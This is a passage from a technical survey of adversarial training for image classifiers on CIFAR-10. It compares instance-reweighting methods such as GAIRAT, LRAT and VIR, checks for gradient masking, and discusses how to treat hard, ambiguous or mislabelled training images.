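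Later work has adopted the finding more often than tested it. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) includes the FOSC in a testing tool that screens networks before running attacks that need more compute. Of the configurations the screening flagged for gradient masking, 92% had it, but that figure doesn't measure how many masked networks the screening missed. Talluri cites the TRADES result without repeating the experiment.

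*MemLoss* (2025) tested its TRADES-based CIFAR-10 network with more attack steps and restarts and found no sign of masking. This is reassuring about that network, but if masking affects only some training runs, checking one network can miss it.

*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* found that when the training labels were random, TRADES converged and had relatively stable gradients, while ordinary adversarial training failed to converge. This is compatible with the 2024 result because convergence depends on gradients with respect to the network's parameters, whereas gradient masking concerns gradients with respect to the picture. Those can become useless even when the network trains smoothly.

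### When attacks disagree about which pictures are fragile

Even without masking, two reasonable attacks can rank pictures differently. In *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary PGD with a version of the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack that uses PGD with the margin loss. For each attack, they selected the 10,000 most vulnerable of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures. The two sets were largely different, both on a network with standard adversarial training and on one trained with GAIRAT.

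They show this in plots but don't give the overlap as a number. Two such sets would share about 2,000 pictures by chance, so the number would help show how serious the disagreement is. They also measured vulnerability differently for each attack, using the true class's probability on the perturbed picture for PGD and the probability margin for CW. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the measures. Scoring both perturbed pictures with the same divergence would separate the effect of the measures from that of the attacks.

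The disagreement matters most when a method gives very little weight to the pictures on which its own attack can't fool the network. GAIRAT gave about four fifths of the training pictures a weight below 0.2. If another attack can fool the network on many of those pictures, the network has had little training on examples where it is still vulnerable.

#### Weighting within each picture's own set of attacks

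The proposed remedy, locally reweighted adversarial training (LRAT), attacks every picture in more than one way and gives each perturbed version its own weight:

w = 2 · √(1 − V)

V is the measure for that attack, so a lower V means a more vulnerable picture and a higher weight. The loss for one picture is

w₁ · CE(q₁, y) + w₂ · CE(q₂, y) + max(0, C − w₁ − w₂) · CE(p, y)

q₁ is the output after PGD, q₂ is the output after CW, p is the clean output and C is 0.1. The last term keeps an image in training when both weights are very small. In the main experiments, this term also included the loss on the PGD version of the image.

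Suppose both attacks move the cat picture to (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). V is 0.3 for PGD and −0.3 for CW, which gives weights of 1.67 and 2.28. For a two-class picture that keeps a probability of 0.99 under both attacks, the weights are 0.20 and 0.28. The cat picture's total weight is about eight times as high, so the method gives fragile pictures more weight overall, although Gao and colleagues describe it as having no global reweighting. The difference is much smaller than in GAIRAT, where the highest weights are many thousands of times the lowest.

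| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 82.88% | 51.16% | 49.74% | 48.57% |
| GAIRAT | 80.97% | 56.29% | 45.77% | 32.57% |
| LRAT | 82.80% | 53.01% | 50.49% | 48.60% |

LRAT improves on standard training under both of the attacks it trains with, and it avoids GAIRAT's collapse. Under AutoAttack, it leads by 0.03 points, well within the variation between tests. On SVHN, it is slightly behind, at 47.65% compared with 47.84%. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the gain is small and attribute this to AutoAttack including attacks that LRAT didn't train on.

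The minimum weight is harder to explain. Removing the last term lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 48.60% to 47.80%. But with the printed settings, that term is zero unless the true class's probability stays above about 99.95% under both attacks, which should be rare on an adversarially trained network. The experiments also rescale the weights to average 1 in each batch, which may change the conditions under which the term applies.

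The simplest safeguard against a false divergence score is to run two attacks on each picture and keep the higher score. Both scores are lower bounds on the picture's worst-case divergence, so the higher one is at least as accurate. The second attack nearly doubles the computation for training.

### The logit-scaling attack on GAIRAT

A small change to PGD exposed much of GAIRAT's weakness. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) attacked networks trained on CIFAR-10 while multiplying the logits by a constant, from 0.01 to 100, before the softmax. They then tested the resulting images on the unchanged networks.

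| Network | 20-step PGD | 20-step PGD, logits × 10 | 40-step PGD, five starts | 40-step PGD, five starts, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

Scaling makes the attack weaker against standard adversarial training and much stronger against GAIRAT. When each network is tested with whichever version of the attack is stronger against it, GAIRAT goes from seven points ahead to nearly three points behind. More steps would not have revealed the problem, since even 200 small steps hardly reduced GAIRAT's accuracy.

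Hitaj and colleagues say that multiplying the logits by ten restores vanished gradients, citing Croce and Hein's experiment. But that experiment divided the logits, because large logits had made the gradient vanish. Multiplying them would normally make the problem worse.

A change in the gradient's direction is a more likely explanation. The cross-entropy gradient lowers the true logit and raises each wrong logit in proportion to its probability. Suppose a ten-class network gives the true class a logit of 1, its nearest rival 0.8 and the other eight classes 0. The rival has only 22% of the wrong classes' total probability, so most of the increase is directed at classes that are unlikely to overtake the true class. Multiplying the logits by ten raises the rival's share to 99.7%, and the attack then behaves almost like a margin attack. If GAIRAT's logits are unusually close together, this would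 explain why scaling helps, why extra steps don't, and why the CW attack also works well against it.

The divergence score has this weakness too when it uses the same cross-entropy PGD. At least 18% of the images that withstood 20-step PGD on the GAIRAT network had an adversarial example that the scaled attack could find.

### Checking the scores

Carlini and colleagues published a long checklist for testing defences, and most of it applies to divergence scores with small changes. A researcher could check the scores from one checkpoint as follows:

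1. Choose a fixed random sample of about 1,000 pictures and compute their scores with the training attack.
2. Double the number of steps, try several step sizes, and start from at least ten random points. If the scores are still rising, double the steps again.
3. Repeat the attack with a second loss that responds to different weaknesses.
4. Run a gradient-free attack, such as Square Attack, and compute the divergence at the picture it finds.
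5. Keep the highest score for each picture, and compare the ranking from the training attack with the rankings from the other attacks.

For the second loss, Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) is a good choice:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

For the clean cat picture, with logits of 1.95, 0.69 and 0, the ratio is −1.26/1.95 = −0.65. The attack is designed to raise this ratio, which becomes positive when the predicted label is wrong. Multiplying every logit by ten leaves the ratio unchanged, so the scale of the logits can't block the attack.

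Kendall's rank correlation is a convenient measure for the last step. Another useful measure is the share of pictures that rank in the most fragile fifth under both attacks, because a weighting method depends most on that group. High agreement is reassuring only if the attacks work differently, since two versions of PGD can miss the same adversarial examples.

The scores below are invented to show what a failed check might look like. The values are in nats.

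| Picture | Training attack | More steps and restarts | DLR loss | Gradient-free | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| D | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| E | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Adding steps and restarts leaves the ranking unchanged, so the rank correlation with the training attack is 1 and the scores seem reliable. Switching to the DLR loss moves D from fourth place to first, which changes the order of three of the ten pairs and lowers the correlation to 0.4. The gradient-free attack gives lower scores than the training attack on A, B, C and E, as expected, but a score almost ten times as high on D. This is strong evidence of masking around D. A method that relied on the training attack would have given one of its lowest scores to the most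 fragile picture.

The gradient-based part of the check, with 100 steps from each of ten starts for each of two losses, takes about as much computation as three and a half epochs of ten-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10. That is little enough to repeat the check a few times per run, and a smaller sample would allow more frequent checks. TRADES runs can become unstable and recover, so a single check at the end could miss a period when the scores were wrong. Passing every check doesn't prove that the scores are right, because a stronger attack may exist.

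## When giving fragile examples more weight hurts

Even an accurate divergence score shows only that an attack changes the network's output on an image, not that training harder on that image would help. The usual argument for emphasizing fragile images is that a network can't fit every perturbed image, and that the many safe images outweigh the few fragile ones in training.

Li and Spratling (2025), in *Robust shortcut and disordered robustness*, give another reason to shift training effort toward fragile examples. Adversarial training can lower the total loss by letting some images become more vulnerable while others improve by more, which they call the robust shortcut. On CIFAR-10, they measured each training image's vulnerability as the rise in its loss under attack. During training, the most vulnerable tenth of the images got worse and the least vulnerable tenth got better. At the checkpoint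 where the network was most robust, an attack within the budget could fool it on about 20% of the training images, while about half kept their label at twice the budget. For about 14%, moving the image any distance in the attack's direction left the prediction unchanged, even when the picture had become meaningless to a person. They call this disordered robustness. Moving some training effort to fragile images seems safe because the easy ones have so much robustness to spare.

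### What weighting does to the margins

To check whether weighting has the intended effect, Kanai and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training and with GAIRAT, MAIL, MART and MMA, then plotted the logit margins of the perturbed training images. The histogram for standard training has two peaks, one for easy images with large margins and one for hard images with margins near zero. Each of the other four methods gives a single, sharper peak near zero. The hard images gained little margin and the easy ones lost most of theirs, which made the easy images vulnerable to attacks stronger than the one used in training. This plausibly explains the poor AutoAttack results of GAIRAT and MAIL.

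A small logit margin could also mean that all the logits are small. Kanai and colleagues therefore compared each margin with a gradient-based estimate of how far an attack could move it. Scaling the logits changes both by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Most of the weighting methods still left more images at risk than standard training did.

They explain the result with a model of a single image whose logits can move freely. The logits start at zero and follow the gradient of a weighted cross-entropy loss. With K classes, weight w and a long training time t, the margin is roughly

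margin ≈ ln(K · w · t)

Because the weight is inside the logarithm, doubling it adds only 0.69 to the margin.

The same formula may explain why the easy images lose more than the hard ones gain. Suppose a method gives 80% of the images a weight of 0.01 and the other 20% a weight of 4.96, for an average of 1. Compared with equal weights, the 20% gain 1.6 in margin and the 80% lose 4.6. In a real network, all images share one set of parameters, so their margins can't move independently like this, and the hardest images may gain even less.

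Kanai and colleagues propose changing the loss on hard images instead of its weight. Their one-vs-the-rest loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

−z_y + Σₖ ln(1 + exp(zₖ))

For the clean cat picture, this loss is 1.92, compared with a cross-entropy of 0.36. In the single-image model, it eventually produces twice the margin that cross-entropy does, whatever the weights. In real training on CIFAR-10, the ratio was 1.87.

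The full method, SOVR, uses this loss on the images with the smallest margins in each batch (40% of them in the main CIFAR-10 experiment) and cross-entropy on the others. On a PreActResNet-18, it raised AutoAttack accuracy from 48.0% to 49.4%. Combining it with TRADES raised accuracy from 48.8%, for TRADES alone, to 49.8%. Using this loss on every image increased the margins further but also widened the gap between training and test accuracy. Concentrating on small-margin images can therefore improve robustness under a strong attack, at least when the other images keep the cross-entropy loss.

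### Whether divergence weights do the same

The study didn't include VIR, but its argument applies to any method that multiplies a cross-entropy loss by a weight, including VIR-AT. VIR-AT's main protection is the minimum weight, β.

The single-image model gives a rough idea of how much β helps. In VIR-AT, at a divergence of 0.5, the weights of images with confidence 0.3 and 0.9 differ by a factor of 24, which corresponds to a margin difference of 3.2. In GAIRAT, an image that fails after three attack steps gets more than 140,000 times the weight of one that withstands all ten, which corresponds to a margin difference of 11.9.

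VIR's weighting starts late, which should also help. Easy images train at full weight for the first 75 epochs. In the model, lowering their weight after that only slows the growth of their margins. In a real network, weight decay and updates for other images could still shrink those margins.

The published results fit this account. VIR-AT roughly matches standard adversarial training under AutoAttack, while GAIRAT falls far behind. Setting β to zero lowered VIR-AT's score by 0.9 points. VIR-TRADES should be even safer, because its weights affect only the KL penalty and never fall below 1.6. A histogram of VIR's logit margins would test this account directly.

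### Hard examples and memorization

Extra weight is also wasted on an image if the network can learn nothing general from it. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often the network had misclassified them during training. They adversarially trained one network on all 50,000 images and another without the 5,000 hardest. The network trained on all the images reached up to 100% accuracy under attack on those 5,000, while the other scored 0%. When they held out the 5,000 easiest images instead, the network still classified many of them correctly. They conclude that adversarial training fits the hard images only by memorizing their labels.

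Training on hard images alone gave a similarly stark result.

| Training set | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest images | 78.46% | 61.63% | 39.56% |
| 10,000 hardest images | 77.60% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

*On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that PGD training fails on the 10,000 hardest images. Those images caused severe robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls late in training, while the 10,000 easiest caused none. Adversarial training on the hard images led to robust accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing, even though they were almost as useful as the easy ones in ordinary training.

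Lee and colleagues then removed images from the full training set. They measured robust accuracy with Adaptive Auto Attack, which sets its starting points automatically and soon stops attacking images it is unlikely to break.

| Images removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing the hardest fifth of the data raised robust accuracy by 1.56 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.49 points. Removing more than a fifth made robust accuracy fall again. The benefit was also smaller at smaller attack budgets. At 2/255, removing the hardest tenth lowered robust accuracy from 83.04% to 82.70%.

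In another test, they gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels. Robust accuracy at the end of training hardly changed, falling from 46.07% to 45.67%, whereas removing the images raised it to 48.81%. The correct labels had therefore contributed almost nothing to robustness. Random labels did lower clean accuracy, from 86.82% to 82.31%.

Lee and colleagues also prove that adding hard examples lowers robust accuracy. But the proof assumes that hard examples contain no robust features, which is close to the conclusion, so the experiments are better evidence.

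### Softening labels in proportion to difficulty

Removing an image discards whatever it could teach, and the best cutoff varies with the attack budget. Lee and colleagues therefore keep every image but make the labels of hard ones less certain. Their method, difficulty-proportional label smoothing, works as follows:

1. Train normally until epoch 90, counting how often the network misclassifies each clean image.
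2. Rescale the counts to a difficulty s between 0 for the easiest image and 1 for the hardest.
3. Set the target probability of the true class to 1 − (1 − λ)s, and divide the rest equally among the other classes.

With λ = 0.5, the CIFAR-10 setting, an image with difficulty 0.6 gets a target of 0.7 for its true class and about 0.033 for each of the other nine. The next table compares this method with other treatments on CIFAR-10. One of them, equal softening, uses about the same amount of smoothing on average as this method.

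| Treatment | Standard training, clean | Standard training, robust | TRADES, clean | TRADES, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% | 85.66% | 54.08% |
| Remove the hardest tenth | 86.44% | 52.56% | 84.07% | 54.64% |
| Soften all labels equally | 86.96% | 51.99% | 86.32% | 54.02% |
| Reweight by difficulty | 86.10% | 53.20% | 84.63% | 54.88% |
| Soften by difficulty | 87.13% | 54.03% | 85.36% | 55.19% |

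Softening by difficulty gives the highest robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy only slightly. With standard training, the five harder classes gained 3.5 points and the five easier ones gained 1.0, so the average didn't improve at the expense of the harder classes. The reweighting result also matters for VIR. Lee and colleagues' version of reweighting beat standard training by 1.4 points, and it appears to give hard images less weight. They don't print the formula, but they describe pruning as a weight of zero.

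However, soft labels can make accuracy under PGD overstate a network's robustness. On SVHN, the method raised accuracy by 23.65 points under PGD but by only 6.81 under the stronger attack. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this gap resembles gradient masking, so a divergence score computed on such a network needs the checks described in the previous section.

*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* suggests that softer labels help because "100% cat" may be the right target for a clean picture but too certain for a perturbed version near the boundary between cats and dogs. Two networks trained from different random starts largely agreed on which images had the highest loss under attack, with a rank correlation of 0.85, so the difficulty lies mainly in the data. The paper also compared filtering out suspect images with a penalty that keeps each prediction close to the network's own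 running average. Standard training reached 47.74% accuracy under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint but fell to 41.84% by the end. Filtering ended at 48.49% and the penalty at 49.62%.

### Connecting accumulated error to divergence

Lee and colleagues measure an image's difficulty by the network's accumulated error on the clean image, which can differ sharply from the divergence score. An image that the network confidently misclassifies in every epoch has the highest possible difficulty but usually a low divergence score. In VIR, the confidence factor gives such an image a high weight, and the low divergence score reduces that weight. The evidence on memorization therefore counts more against the confidence factor than against the divergence score.

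The two measures may coincide when memorization begins. At first, the network gives a hard image's true class a low probability both with and without the attack, so the score is low. Once it has memorized the clean image but not the perturbed one, the two outputs differ widely and the score rises. Lee and colleagues found that robust accuracy on hard training images began to climb just after the first drop in the learning rate, when robust accuracy on test images began to fall. VIR starts to vary its weights one epoch after the first learning-rate drop in its own schedule. Some of the highest scores may therefore belong to images the network is just starting to memorize.

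This is a conjecture, but an experiment could test it:

1. Record every image's divergence score at several checkpoints, along with its accumulated error.
2. Count how many of the highest-scoring tenth are also among the hardest tenth.
3. Remove equal numbers of high-scoring and low-scoring images with similar accumulated error, and retrain.

If removing the high-scoring images lowered robust accuracy more, those images would be worth emphasizing, but if it raised robust accuracy more, a high score would be a reason for caution about giving an image more weight. Lee and colleagues also tried three other measures of difficulty, and all three improved on unsoftened labels, so a divergence-based version of their method would be worth including.

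### Conflicting results on vulnerable images

Li and Spratling found evidence that extra regularization on vulnerable images helps. They fine-tuned an adversarially trained network, penalizing the change in logits between clean and perturbed images for only the most vulnerable tenth of each batch. Accuracy under PGD rose from 51.78% to 55.95%, and the share of training images whose loss increased by at least 1 under attack fell from 12.38% to 0.14%.

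Their full method also trains against small changes to the network's parameters. It penalizes every image, with a weight that falls from 1 for the most vulnerable in the batch to nearly 0 for the least. On a WideResNet-34-10, it raised AutoAttack accuracy from 53.42% to 56.46%. The same method with equal weights reached 56.20%, so almost all of the gain came from the penalty and the parameter changes. Varying the weights added the other 0.26 points, which is not much more than the variation between runs. If the equal weights were all 1, varying them also halved the average penalty, which could explain why clean accuracy rose by half a point.

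Their measure of vulnerability is closely related to the divergence score. The rise in loss is ln(p_y/q_y), and the true class's term in the divergence is p_y times that. The two measures differ most on confident mistakes, where the loss can rise sharply while the divergence stays low. They can also differ when an attack raises the true class's probability. If that probability goes from 0.8 to 0.9 in a two-class output, the loss falls by 0.12 while the divergence is positive, at 0.044.

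Other evidence favours less pressure on hard images. In *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, Ge, Li and colleagues keep a running average, over epochs, of the probability the model assigns to each image's true class under attack. They call the images with the lowest averages accuracy-crucial, because methods differ mainly in clean accuracy on them, and the images with the highest averages robustness-crucial, because methods differ mainly in robust accuracy on those.

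To test this, they trained a network with TRADES and changed the loss for either the hardest or the easiest 30% of the images after the first drop in the learning rate. Three results stand out:

- Weakening the KL penalty gained more clean accuracy, and lost less robustness, on the hard images than on the easy ones.
- Strengthening it gained more robustness, and lost less clean accuracy, on the easy images.
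- Giving the clean loss on hard images more weight raised clean accuracy but caused severe robust overfitting.

Ge and colleagues therefore increase the KL coefficient steadily from the hardest image to the easiest. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this gave a better trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD than TRADES with a fixed coefficient.

ARoW does the opposite, strengthening the penalty where the true class's probability under attack is low, and it also improved on TRADES. The two studies used different attacks for the comparison and ended up with different average penalties, so they don't settle whether it is better to strengthen or weaken the penalty on fragile examples. The answer may depend on which images count as hard. An image that is fragile at the current checkpoint may have done well on average over all epochs, and extra training on it is more likely to help than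 extra training on an image the network has never learned.

For training with single-step attacks, Ge and colleagues shrink the perturbation on hard images instead of changing a penalty. With FastAT, which adds a random start to FGSM, this raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 76.13% to 89.22% but lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 38.94% to 37.27%. It also prevented catastrophic overfitting over 100 epochs. With GradAlign, another single-step method, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 38.41% to 40.58%, and clean accuracy rose by half a point.

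### Mislabelled and ambiguous images

A wrong label can give an image a high weight even when the attack barely changes the network's output, and the extra weight pushes the network towards the wrong label. Suppose a picture of a cat is labelled "dog". The network gives "cat" a probability of 0.98 and "dog" 0.02, and the attack lowers "dog" to 0.002. The divergence is only 0.028, but the confidence factor is so high that VIR-AT gives the picture a weight of 0.169. That is nearly 11 times the weight of a correctly labelled picture with confidence 0.6 and divergence 0.5.

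If the network later memorizes the wrong label, it might give "dog" a probability of 0.7 on the clean picture, and an attack might return it to 0.1. The divergence is then 1.03, even though the attack has restored the right answer. The score can therefore be low or high for the same labelling error, depending on the stage of training. High training accuracy doesn't show that the labels are right, because TRADES can memorize completely random labels.

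Ambiguous images need different treatment, because no single label is fully right. Ge and colleagues note that people also struggle to recognize many of the hardest images. If a blurred picture could show a cat or a dog, it is reasonable for the network to split its output between the two, and a small perturbation will easily change which class leads. Training the network to put nearly all the probability on one class would remove that split.

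One way to find mislabelled and ambiguous images is to split the training set into five parts and train five networks, each leaving out a different part. Each image is then classified by the network that was not trained on it. A confident prediction of another class suggests a wrong label, and a prediction split between classes suggests ambiguity. Unusual but correctly labelled images can look like labelling errors, so a person should check the flagged ones.

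### Choosing a treatment

No study has compared all four treatments on images with high divergence scores, so the following guide is a starting point for experiments. It assumes that stronger attacks have confirmed the score.

| What the checks find | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The label is right, and networks that never saw the image classify the clean version correctly | Raise its weight moderately, or use the one-vs-the-rest loss | Other images support the same answer, so the network can probably learn to defend it |
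| The image is ambiguous, or only networks that trained on it get it right | Soften its label | The image still contributes without forcing the network to memorize a certain answer |
| The network learns the clean image but still fails on the perturbed one late in training | Shrink its perturbation, or lower its KL coefficient | The full attack may ask for more than the network can learn |
| The label is wrong | Correct it, or drop the image if that isn't possible | More training would reinforce the error |

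Raising an example's weight is the riskiest choice for robustness under strong attacks. A minimum for the other weights limits the damage to easy images, and a cap keeps a few extreme scores from dominating a batch. If memorization has already begun, softening the label is safer. Lee and colleagues got slightly better results by softening labels before the first learning-rate drop than by waiting for it.

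Whether to soften a label or shrink a perturbation depends partly on the goal. In the experiments above, softening mainly raised robust accuracy, while shrinking the perturbation in FastAT greatly raised clean accuracy but slightly reduced robustness. Someone who needs protection at the full perturbation budget therefore has reason to be cautious about shrinking perturbations.

Dropping correctly labelled images should be the last resort. It lowers clean accuracy, and the hardest images are concentrated in a few classes, so a single cutoff removes far more from some classes than from others. With TRADES, removing the hardest tenth overall raised robust accuracy by 0.56 points. Removing the hardest tenth of each class avoided the imbalance but raised robust accuracy by only 0.14 points.
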